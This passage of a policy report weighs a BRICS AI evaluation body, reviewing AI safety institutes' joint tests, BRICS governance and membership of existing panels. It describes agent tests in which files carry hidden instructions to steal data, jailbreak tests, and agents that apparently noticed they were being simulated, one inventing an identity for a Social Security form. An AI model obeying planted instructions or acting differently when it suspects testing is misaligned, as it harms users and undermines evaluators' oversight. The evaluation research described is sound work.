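| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. Singapore and the United States used the same eight. When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the text and how much text the model could write before the program cut it off.

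An invented problem shows how test software can change a model's score without any change in the model's ability. A shop sells 12 boxes of eight pencils, and customers return five boxes. How many pencils do the customers keep? The model writes that 12 minus 5 is 7, that 7 times 8 is 56, and that the customers kept 56 pencils. A grading program that takes the last number finds 56 and marks the answer correct. Another that searches for the words "the answer is" finds nothing and marks it wrong. If a third program stops the model after the first calculation, the last number is 7, which is also wrong.

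Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the corrections, or 63 more correct answers in every 1,000. The British score was close to the American one but still 1.6 points lower, a little more than their two error margins combined.

The SQuAD2.0 gap was larger, and nobody had made a mistake. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

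F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scoring program for this test compares the words in the model's reply with those in the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Lake Victoria" and the model replies, "It starts at Lake Victoria." The reply contains both required words, so its recall is 1, but only two of its five words match, so its precision is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57. If the model had been instructed to reply with the name alone and had done so, it would have scored 1. The American team spent extra time on such instructions and on making the model reason before answering, and its score was 9.4 points higher than Britain's.

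A common protocol can prevent gaps like the one on GSM8K by fixing the output limit and the grading program in advance. It can also make everyone use the same prompt on SQuAD2.0, but somebody still has to choose that prompt. Basic instructions give a score closer to what a casual user would get, while careful prompting better shows what the model can do at its best. A government worried about expert hackers would want the score from careful prompting, but a school buying a homework assistant might care more about the score from basic instructions.

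Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, for which less training text exists. But the testers gave it worked examples in English throughout, which may partly explain the gap. The network's members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

Native speakers were central to the second exercise, which the network summarised in February 2025. Singapore led the main part with Japan. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

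The English test set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Translators produced more than 6,000 new prompts from it. Singapore ran them on both models, and a third model judged whether each response was safe and relevant. Staff at the other institutes checked its judgments in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

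Human raters judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Both models unexpectedly did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

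The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Usually, the judge had wrongly accepted a response because it included a disclaimer. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample needed and recommended seeing a lawyer. The judge accepted this response because it was factual and came with a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the user invade the man's privacy.

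The human reviewers were also an imperfect standard, because most languages had only a few and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same response again. The reported scores come from only one run in each language.

Translation caused subtler problems. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, found that translation software kept producing Mandarin instead. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help to break copyright, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there. BRICS countries have very different laws on speech, privacy and copyright, so a shared test of "harmful" answers would need many adjustments for local law.

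A separate part of the exercise covered hacking. Britain ran more than 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks on Mistral Large, using a public test called Cybench and an internal one from France, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no hacking scores but reports that the institutes, having learned from the pilot, agreed on all their prompts for these tests beforehand, which saved time when they compared results.

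### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, including the European Commission, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not listed as a participant, although the hacking tests used American code. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts of the exercise.

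Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its staff gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Hindi for the first time. Some tasks were plainly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data. A third set contained ordinary jobs with a trap, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no one could be harmed.

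The larger agent, a closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller, open-weight one averaged 23%. These results are worse than those for conversation, but the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, so it does not show that the larger agent behaved dangerously more than half the time. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools on an ordinary job. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English broke down during execution. Seah and colleagues recommend separate figures for each kind of task.

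Automated grading got worse. One judge model's grades differed from the human reviewers' on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23 to 41%. Both judge models misclassified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some also passed agents that had started on a crime and then paused to ask a question, while human reviewers failed those agents for starting.

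Translators now had to translate software as well as prose, covering about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. If they put a customer's name into Telugu script in the task but left it in English in the tool, the agent would search for the name and find no match. The test would then record a failure that had nothing to do with safety. The institutes caught some of these mismatches by hand but could not test every translated function.

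Some of the fake tools were also unconvincing. A simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the site's usual search commands. A few agents seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity for a US Social Security number application and advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. Evaluators cannot be sure that an agent that suspects a simulation would do the same with a real form.

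Britain led the other half, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-weight models on 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 from an easier set called Intercode, and colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. To find out which settings matter, they changed one at a time:

- Different instructions made no significant difference, and neither did taking away individual tools.
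- More randomness in the model's choice of words (a higher "temperature") hurt one model and not the other.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. One model ran out of allowance on 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly going in circles.
- Repetition mattered a great deal. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some of its ten attempts and failed them on others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

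The finding on repetition casts doubt on the fraud and leakage results, which came from one run per model and language. Instructions also made a big difference on SQuAD2.0, so testers have to record every setting, even one that hardly mattered in an earlier test.

Singapore and South Korea tested agents for data leaks again in a smaller exercise in June 2026. The exercise covered only routine work in which nobody attacks the agent (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The two institutes designed more realistic tasks and tools so that the results would better reflect actual use (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*).

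### The shared protocol

The members turned these lessons into common advice. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published much more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

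It addresses the pilot's problems fairly directly. It recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders for the models they compare. They may adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do, but they must record what they tried and why. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. This check might have exposed the problem with Singapore's 89.9% result within a day.

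The guidance also asks evaluators to divide their questions into three groups. With 200 questions, they might use four to explore the model's behaviour, about 150 to improve the prompts, and the remaining 46 for the final score. If they improved the prompts on the questions used for the final score, they could end up with prompts that work well on those questions and few others. The network calls this one of the most common and serious errors in the field.

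The protocol does not cover much of what worries governments. It omits attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether AI helps people with a dangerous task more than an internet search would. It also leaves out how to write new tests and interpret results. The protocol would not be enough to evaluate advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons or systems that act on their own, all of which Ramaphosa listed as dangers. It refers to other groups' work on several of the subjects it omits, and a new evaluator could begin there.

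The network has also not settled which steps a small team may skip to save money. France's institute suggests first identifying the decision a test will inform, then running a quick, inexpensive test, and going deeper only if the first results justify it. That is probably good advice for a BRICS body with a modest budget.

### No treaty, no licences

The network grew out of a statement of intent and a mission statement, not a treaty. It cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release, and it does not license models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model either. Some members have their own rules, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those rules do not come from the network. The members warned that nobody should treat the results of their second exercise as a sign that a system is safe or fit for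 release.

Membership does not oblige governments to support each other's testing. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI their new models before release and did not reverse the request until October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

The network publishes its methods, overall scores and many examples of what went wrong. Anyone can download the prompts from the ten-language exercise. But the network does not reveal which model got which score. It named the two models in the second exercise without matching them to their results, and identified those in the third only by letters. France's hacking test is internal. Withholding this information suits exercises meant to study testing methods, but it means a buyer or regulator cannot use the results to choose between products.

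The members have no common rule on what to publish. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible, except test material on hacking and on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing these could help attackers, and developers might train their models on the test questions.

### A club of rich countries?

Nearly all the members are rich, and six of the eight countries besides the United States are its treaty allies. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China's absence notable because China had attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. NIST's remark about authoritarian influence makes it harder to attribute this whole membership pattern to where the technical skills were.

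*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a sympathetic paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding to pay for a secretariat and help members with fewer resources take part. It also suggests working with UN bodies, which could make the network more legitimate and inclusive in return for technical help.

The members mainly emphasise their expertise and openness. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes their institutes as "technical organisations", and their guidance is for evaluators both inside and outside the network. One of their eight points of agreement is that tests should take account of different languages and cultures. Kenya's staff also wrote ten of the fraud tasks used in the exercises and helped to analyse the hacking results.

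This is a reasonable defence of the quality of the work, but it does not give outsiders a say in what the network tests. The institutes have tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Farsi without the Chinese, Indian or Iranian governments taking part. When Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers, it applied the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, because those were the ones its staff knew. Neither of the two multilingual safety exercises covered Russian, Arabic, Portuguese or Amharic. All four have native speakers in BRICS countries and would be an obvious place for a BRICS evaluator to start.

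## How BRICS takes decisions and runs joint projects

A BRICS working group on AI evaluation could be operating within a year or two if no member objected strongly. A laboratory with its own staff and budget would be much harder to set up. BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, its members decide by consensus, and a different country takes the chair each year.

### From a speech to a working group

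BRICS approved its current terms of reference in 2021 and has not published them. *Life After Expansion* (Dória and de Carvalho, 2025), a paper for the South African Institute of International Affairs, reconstructs some of the rules from interviews with Brazilian officials. Each government has a "sherpa", a senior official who collects ideas from ministries at home and negotiates the leaders' texts. Ministers for areas such as health, industry and science hold their own meetings, with support from working groups of officials and specialists.

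The country chairing BRICS may create new working groups, but the rules contain no guidance on closing or merging them. A council of think tanks from the member countries counted 184 BRICS mechanisms in 2025, or 126 after combining those that overlapped.

The robotics working group is a good example of how a subject gets its own body in BRICS, because its rules are public. The process took seven years, although members had little reason to disagree about robotics. According to BRICS's *Terms of Reference of the Intelligent Manufacturing and Robotics Working Group*, industry ministers first encouraged cooperation on robotics standards in 2017. The leaders set up a wider industrial partnership in 2018, and the ministers endorsed a working group within it in 2024.

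The group holds seminars, carries out joint research and follows up on pilot projects. Its chair comes from the country that chairs BRICS that year. It reports annually to the partnership's advisory group, which reports to the industry ministers. It can change its rules only by consensus. Members contribute money and people voluntarily, and may ask the New Development Bank, the BRICS development lender, for help.

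An AI evaluation group with the same rules could compare test methods, much as the network's members do. It would have no guarantee of engineers or computing power for the following year. China would also chair it in 2027, although Chinese companies make many of the open-weight models that would be easiest for the group to test.

South Africa's mechanism may not need every BRICS member to take part. Dória and de Carvalho found that some BRICS bodies, including one on digital financial services, still included only the original BRICS members. A few willing governments could probably start work if the others agreed to let them use the BRICS name.

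### How members reach consensus

One member can in principle block a decision, but negotiators usually look for something everyone can accept, even if it is much weaker than what the sponsor wanted. According to Dória and de Carvalho, negotiators leave some disputes off the agenda, such as the India-China border dispute, and write vaguely about others. If a subject matters enough, they may negotiate for years. For example, in 2023 the leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to consider payments in local currencies, and two years later they had a technical report and a more detailed set of aims.

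Powerful members can also pressure reluctant ones into agreeing. Brazil and India had doubts about enlarging BRICS, but China and Russia pushed hard for it, and Brazil did not want to be isolated. Brazil and India agreed and in return got the "partner country" category, which slowed the growth in full membership. South Africa therefore probably needs at least one of the largest members to want its AI mechanism, but it doesn't need every government to be enthusiastic.

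### The foreign ministers' meeting of May 2026

Consensus can also fail because of an unrelated dispute. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026 but could not agree on a joint statement because they differed over the war in Iran and its effects on the region (Husain, 2026, *BRICS Meeting Ends Without Joint Statement Due To West Asia Differences*). India instead issued a chair's statement, which is one government's account of the discussion rather than a text that all members stand behind.

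India acknowledged "differing views among some members" on the Middle East in one of the 63 paragraphs of its *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Footnotes record a member's reservations about a paragraph on Gaza and the Palestinian Authority, and about another on shipping in the Red Sea. India did not name the objectors.

Indian foreign ministry official Sudhakar Dalela said members had found common ground on almost all matters, according to Lokmat Times' *"BRICS Ministers found common ground despite differences," says MEA*. The text supports him. For example, India recorded no disagreement over AI, and the ministers promised to carry out the AI policy that their leaders had adopted in 2025. However, they could not include that promise in a joint statement because an unrelated war prevented them from issuing one.

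India's World's *The Delhi Meeting* links the failure to the group's enlargement. Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which were on different sides of the dispute, both joined in 2024. The ministers had also failed to agree on a joint statement in April 2025, reportedly over reform of the UN Security Council. Egypt and Ethiopia, which also joined in 2024, support the African Union's demand for two permanent African seats. That position is hard to reconcile with endorsing any one African country. In the compromise that July, China and Russia backed a greater UN role for Brazil and India but did not mention South Africa.

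The leaders reached consensus in September 2026, so the deadlock in May was temporary. The deadlock still suggests that South Africa would be wise to take its proposal to the science or technology ministers. They are less likely to argue about wars, and a working group can begin without a paragraph in a leaders' declaration.

### What the chair controls

The chair chooses the year's theme and priorities, hosts the meetings and decides how many to hold. Russia planned about 250 in 2024, and Brazil cut the number to about 100 in 2025. The chair can also publish a statement on its own authority, as India did in May.

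The chair cannot make the other members agree. As chair in 2025, Brazil made AI governance one of its six priorities and had a separate leaders' statement on it by July. Brazil also proposed a task force to modernise the group's rules, but this achieved very little. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders acknowledged "ongoing efforts" to update the terms of reference and encouraged later chairs to continue. They did agree they needed a common database of BRICS documents, since the websites of past chairs tend to disappear.

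The city of Rio de Janeiro offered BRICS a historic building as a permanent headquarters, but the leaders did not mention the offer in their declaration. A think tank's 2017 proposal for a secretariat also failed. A permanent AI evaluator would need staff and premises, which members have so far declined to give BRICS itself.

A chair's influence also ends after a year. Dória and de Carvalho observe that projects often slow down when the country that championed them hands over the chair. South Africa last held the chair in 2023. In May 2026 the ministers were still discussing the order in which the enlarged group's members should take it, and with about eleven countries taking turns, South Africa may have to wait a long time.

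### A bank, a vaccine centre and a standards agreement

BRICS members have tried very different ways of working together. Ramaphosa mentioned one of them, the BRICS Vaccine Research and Development Centre, in the speech where he made his AI proposal.

| Project | What members promised | What they built | Who pays | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | Loans for infrastructure and sustainable development | A bank with its own treaty | Member governments, which buy shares | Treaty in 2014, more than $30 billion paid out by mid-2025 |
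| Vaccine centre | Joint research and development | A link between national centres | Not public in the leaders' and ministers' statements | Launched in 2022, few substantial results by mid-2025 |
| Standards agreement | A joint voice in setting international standards, including for AI | A signed agreement | Not reported | Signed in July 2026 |

The New Development Bank is the group's most successful joint institution. BRICS leaders asked their finance ministers to study the idea in 2012 and signed the treaty in 2014, and the bank opened in 2015. Any UN member may apply to join, and Bangladesh, Algeria, Colombia, Uruguay and Uzbekistan have done so without being full members of BRICS. The treaty guarantees BRICS countries at least 55% of the votes, however many others join. South Africa could borrow this arrangement if it wants a mechanism that is open to other countries but controlled by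 BRICS, although a guaranteed majority would be harder to defend in a scientific body than in a bank.

The bank also has an Independent Evaluation Office, which judges whether its projects are relevant and effective. Dória and de Carvalho contrast this with BRICS as a whole, which has no formal system for checking whether its projects work. Members have therefore accepted independent evaluation of loans to their own countries, but that precedent does not cover products sold by their companies.

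A treaty and a large sum of money do not guarantee that a BRICS project will be used. When the members founded the New Development Bank, they also created the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a $100 billion emergency fund for countries that run short of foreign currency. By mid-2025, it had made no payments, despite several regional economic crises. Dória and de Carvalho conclude that BRICS projects work best with a clear mandate, committed resources and support from more than one chair.

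The vaccine centre had a slower start. The leaders welcomed the idea at their 2018 summit in Johannesburg, and the centre opened in 2022, after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 the leaders praised its work, including an "Electronic R&D Stock", presumably a shared online collection of research. Dória and de Carvalho, citing the think tanks' survey, found that the centre was still in the early stages of producing substantial results. In September 2025 the foreign ministers still wrote of the "necessity to promote vaccine cooperation" through it.

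Linking national centres is probably the easiest model for Ramaphosa's mechanism to follow. Governments would not have to agree on a building or a host country, and each would pay for its own people. But the mechanism would be limited by what the centres can do, and not every BRICS country has a public body that can test advanced AI. The network of AI safety institutes follows the same model, and its joint tests worked because several members already had engineers who could run them.

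The standards agreement is the newest and the most directly related to AI. Members signed it in Bengaluru, India, in July 2026, according to China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026). The state-owned newspaper calls it the group's first joint attempt to set international AI standards, and quotes a Chinese researcher who expects members to work together in the organisations that write those standards. The article does not give a budget or timetable.

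Standards matter for evaluation because they can specify how to test a product. If members agreed on a method for testing models in Hindi, Portuguese and Arabic, they could propose it to an international standards body, but they would still need somebody to run the tests. In the same month, *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, found that BRICS lacked effective arrangements for cooperation on technical standards, data and cybersecurity.

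### What BRICS has promised the UN

The group already has an AI policy, and parts of it are awkward for South Africa's proposal. BRICS leaders declared the UN central to governing AI in their July 2025 Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. They wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs", and warned that too many separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities. They also promised to help put the UN panel and the Global Dialogue into operation, a month before the General Assembly settled the rules for both.

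In September 2025 the BRICS foreign ministers welcomed the new panel and Dialogue and stressed the need for collective work on AI governance at the UN. In May 2026 they promised to implement the leaders' statement, so this was still the policy four months before Ramaphosa spoke.

Other parts of the leaders' statement help his case. The leaders recognised the "complementary roles of regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks", so they did not give the UN a monopoly. They wanted humans to have "ultimate authority and oversight", which is close to his principles of human control. They asked for independent audits, though specifically to detect bias and discrimination. They supported open-source AI partly because outsiders can scrutinise and audit it. They also urged caution about artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and worried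 that it would be concentrated in a few hands.

### Would a BRICS evaluator duplicate the UN's work?

Whether the proposal fits this policy depends mostly on what the mechanism would do. If it only assessed research, it would duplicate the UN panel, and it is hard to see how the leaders could approve that given what they wrote in 2025. They could fund more studies of AI in developing countries without creating a second panel.

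Model evaluation is easier to defend because the UN panel cannot test models and no BRICS country belongs to the network of institutes that does. A BRICS testing body could publish its results for the panel to review, which would make the panel less dependent on companies. Members who dislike the idea could still argue that the UN should do the testing, but the UN would need money and access to models.

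Two other limits in the leaders' statement would affect the design. The leaders want AI governance to respect national laws and sovereignty, so a BRICS body that could order a member to withdraw a model would not fit. They also restricted their guidelines to non-military uses of AI. Criminals and armies both want to know whether a model can break into a power company's network, so members would have to decide how much of that testing counts as civilian and who may see the results.

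Governments are also likely to interpret the policy differently. Jiang and colleagues group Brazil, India, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as countries that prefer to work on AI ethics and standards through the UN. South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia make more use of regional organisations, while Russia prefers BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that also includes China. These categories are broad, and a country can work through several organisations, but they suggest that Brazil and India would raise the most serious questions about duplication. Both are founding members whose support South Africa would want.

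### China's offers

South Africa's proposal competes for attention with several from China. On the day Ramaphosa spoke, Xi Jinping proposed five initiatives, on AI, trade and investment, digital industry, smart manufacturing and developing talent, according to Xinhua's *Xi proposes initiatives on "greater BRICS" cooperation* (2026). The day before, he had proposed another on using AI in industry, according to Hindustan Times's *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026).

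The AI initiative centres on an open-source community, where developers in BRICS countries could presumably share models and code. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translates this as a "zone". China would also support joint work on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and hold seminars and training courses. Xi separately offered a shared cloud platform for digital industry, according to *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China made these offers in September, and the reports give no budget or opening date.

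The China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, which Xi announced at the 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, is further along. An expert at the centre told China Daily that it had held 55 events to match AI companies with customers and had trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, or fewer than two per country. Most BRICS projects have done less after two years. The centre serves BRICS but is Chinese, so China could open it without first persuading ten other governments to share the cost.

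China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would admit countries outside BRICS and would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. When its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025, China presented it mainly as a way to share innovation, help developing countries and coordinate rules and standards. Evaluation could be part of coordinating rules and standards, but China did not present the organisation as a testing body.

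Xi's BRICS initiatives, as reported, and the China-BRICS centre's activities do not include independent evaluation either. Both would help countries obtain and use AI, so they are closest to the investment part of Ramaphosa's package. Jiang Qingquan, a BRICS researcher at Xiamen University of Technology, told China Daily that global discussions had fixated on security risks and neglected the development gap. He would address how all countries can get access to AI before turning to regulation, whereas Ramaphosa wanted investment and safeguards at the same time.

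Chinese researchers have nevertheless suggested something close to an evaluator. Two months before the summit, Jiang and colleagues recommended BRICS guidelines for "AI Security Assessment and Certification", shared tools for identifying risks, and mutually recognised methods for auditing algorithms. They would draw partly on South Africa's experience of auditing government cloud services, but expect China to supply much of the technical expertise. Their proposal is academic advice, not government policy. A certificate valid in every BRICS country would also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell their models there, a commercial effect that Ramaphosa did not mention.

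### India's response

Indian commentators were interested in the open-source offer but wary of it. Deng summarises an Indian Express analysis that described it as a possible alternative to the closed models of large American companies. India is also paying for its own computing power and models, so a shared BRICS system would have to fit alongside them. The Times of India expressed more concern about security and dependence on Chinese technology. Before the summit, Sagar Vishnoi of the Indian organisation Future Shift Labs had warned in the Hindustan Times that a country does not become independent by swapping Western suppliers for others.

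A Chinese state paper selected these views from newspapers and analysts, and the Indian government may disagree with them. But Hu Zhiyong, a Chinese specialist on India, told Global Times that political mistrust would make joint projects difficult, and cited India's security checks on Chinese technology and investment. South Africa was more supportive, since Ramaphosa endorsed Xi's "AI ecosystem" in his speech.

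India's worries could help the South African proposal, because a government that is unsure about using a Chinese model has good reason to want it tested first. However, it would want a tester that China does not control, and China holds the BRICS chair for 2027.

### China in the chair

Xi gave no date or city for the 2027 summit when he spoke in New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *China to host 2027 Brics summit* (2026). IANS's *Together, we will usher in third golden decade of BRICS cooperation* (2026) reported that he promised to use the year to build consensus and plan with all parties. Incoming chairs normally promise this, and it does not commit China to anything on AI evaluation.

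The most specific forecast comes from Farhana Paruk, a Cape Town-based expert on China-Africa relations. In Xinhua's *China's 2027 BRICS chairmanship to further deepen cooperation, says expert* (2026), she suggested that China could expand "AI governance dialogues" and "shared testbeds", though she was describing what she expected, not a Chinese plan. Engineers could use a testbed, a place to try out technology, to look for dangerous behaviour or simply to check that a crop-monitoring system works.

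If the 2021 rules still apply, China could on its own initiative create a working group on AI evaluation in 2027. It could also leave the subject off its list of priorities, and South Africa would then have to raise it through its sherpa or at a ministers' meeting. If China adopted the proposal, the proposal would gain money, engineers and a place on the agenda. Other members, especially India, would also have a reason to ask for firm rules on who runs the tests before they agreed to anything.

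## Which countries take part and who chooses the experts

Every BRICS member has at least one person in the groups that assess AI research, but no member takes part in the network's joint tests. A BRICS body would correct a large imbalance in testing and a smaller one in research. Its independence, which Ramaphosa wanted, would depend on who appoints the experts, who approves their text, who pays and who can block publication.

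### Membership of the existing bodies

The table covers the eleven full members that the South African Presidency lists, with four others for comparison. The nationalities come from the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, and the network's membership comes from UK AISI. The fourth column uses a July 2025 list of advisers in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The last column gives the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the UN panel's members.

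| | Nationals on the UN panel | In the network | On the Safety Report's advisory panel | Vote on the UN panel's members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1 | No | Yes | In favour or not voting |
| Russia | 1 | No | No | In favour |
| India | 1 | No | Yes | In favour or not voting |
| China | 2 | No | Yes | In favour |
| South Africa | 1 | No | No | In favour or not voting |
| Egypt | 1 | No | No | In favour or not voting |
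| Ethiopia | 1 | No | No | In favour or not voting |
| Iran | 1 | No | No | In favour or not voting |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | No | Yes | In favour or not voting |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | No | Yes | In favour or not voting |
| Indonesia | 0 | No | Yes | In favour or not voting |
| United States | 2 | Yes | In 2025, but not for the 2026 edition | Against |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Yes | Yes | In favour |
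| European Union | 10, from nine countries | Yes | Yes | No vote of its own |
| Kenya | 0 | Yes | Yes | In favour or not voting |

The vote column is the least certain, because the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, lists only the countries that voted against or abstained. The entries for Russia, China and Britain come from Newsday. Iran's delegate spoke at the meeting, so Iran probably voted in favour too. Some of the other BRICS members may have been among the 72 countries that did not vote.

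*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries, with only the United States missing from the July 2025 list of 30. Two Americans still sit on the UN panel, although their government voted against it.

### How well BRICS is represented

BRICS nationals hold ten of the UN panel's 40 seats. BRICS has eleven of the UN's 193 member states and about half of the world's people, so its share of the seats is larger than its share of countries but smaller than its share of population. EU nationals also hold ten seats, although the EU has about a ninth as many people as BRICS. The rule that no more than two panel members may share a nationality mainly limits India and China, though India currently has only one member.

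Brazil, China, India and the United Arab Emirates have people on both the UN panel and the Safety Report's advisory panel. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have people only on the advisory panel, while South Africa, Russia, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran have people only on the UN panel. These five have no advisory seats because Britain offered them to the countries it had invited to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Britain could still invite South Africa to join the advisory panel.

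Nationality is a rough measure of whose experience a panel draws on. Three of the ten BRICS nationals work outside BRICS. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt teaches in Zurich, and Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras holds both of India's places.

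A body limited to the eleven BRICS members would leave out many developing countries that already take part elsewhere. These include Kenya, the network's only African member, and Rwanda, which has a seat on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Eleven of the UN panel's members come from developing countries that are not full BRICS members: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, Türkiye and Uganda. Nigeria and Uganda are BRICS partners, so they might get in if the mechanism were open to partners. Pakistan would need India's consent.

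Some large countries would remain outside all these bodies. Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania together have well over 300 million people. None has a national on the UN panel, a seat on the advisory panel or a place in the network, and none is a BRICS member or partner.

### The case for a BRICS body

Iran's delegate told the General Assembly in February that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that BRICS foreign ministers had made a similar demand in September 2025. The argument is partly about fairness, since AI affects people everywhere but a few countries judge its safety. It is also about the quality of the evidence, because testers tend to look for the dangers they know.

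The network's fraud tests included an application for an American Social Security number. Brazilian engineers might instead test whether an agent would help a criminal trick people into sending money through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A model could refuse the American request but help with the Brazilian one, and nobody would know without the second test. The UN panel runs no tests, so adding a seat to it would not solve this problem.

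BRICS includes only some developing countries, and its eleven member governments decide among themselves whom to admit. The foreign ministers themselves wanted globally representative governance under the UN, where every country has a vote. South Africa could answer that no UN testing body exists, and that a BRICS body open to all developing countries would be better than waiting for one.

Another option is for BRICS countries to join the network of AI safety institutes instead. That might work for Brazil, India, Indonesia or South Africa, but it seems very unlikely for China, Russia or Iran while the American institute takes part to counter "authoritarian influence". Joining would also mean accepting an agenda that others had started. However, it would cost less than creating a new body, and members could learn from colleagues who have already made expensive mistakes.

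BRICS members would have unequal influence even if they had equal seats. China has far more AI companies and engineers than Ethiopia, and it trains officials and researchers from other developing countries. Mzekandaba reported that Li Xiuquan of the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China told a conference in Shanghai that China had run many exchange programmes to build AI skills in the global South. If most of the mechanism's engineers learned their methods from China, they could still do good work, but the mechanism would add fewer new perspectives than its membership would lead one to expect.

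### How governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries

The best-known precedent for an international scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the UN's weather and environment agencies founded in 1988. It reviews published research for 195 member governments. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors from these nominees. The authors are unpaid, and governments cover most other costs through voluntary contributions.

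The authors write a report that can run to thousands of pages. Governments comment on drafts and then accept the finished report as a whole, without editing its sentences. For the summary for policymakers, the few dozen pages that ministers and journalists read, delegates meet the authors for about a week and go through the text line by line. Any delegation can object to a sentence or suggest other words, and the chair moves on when nobody still objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

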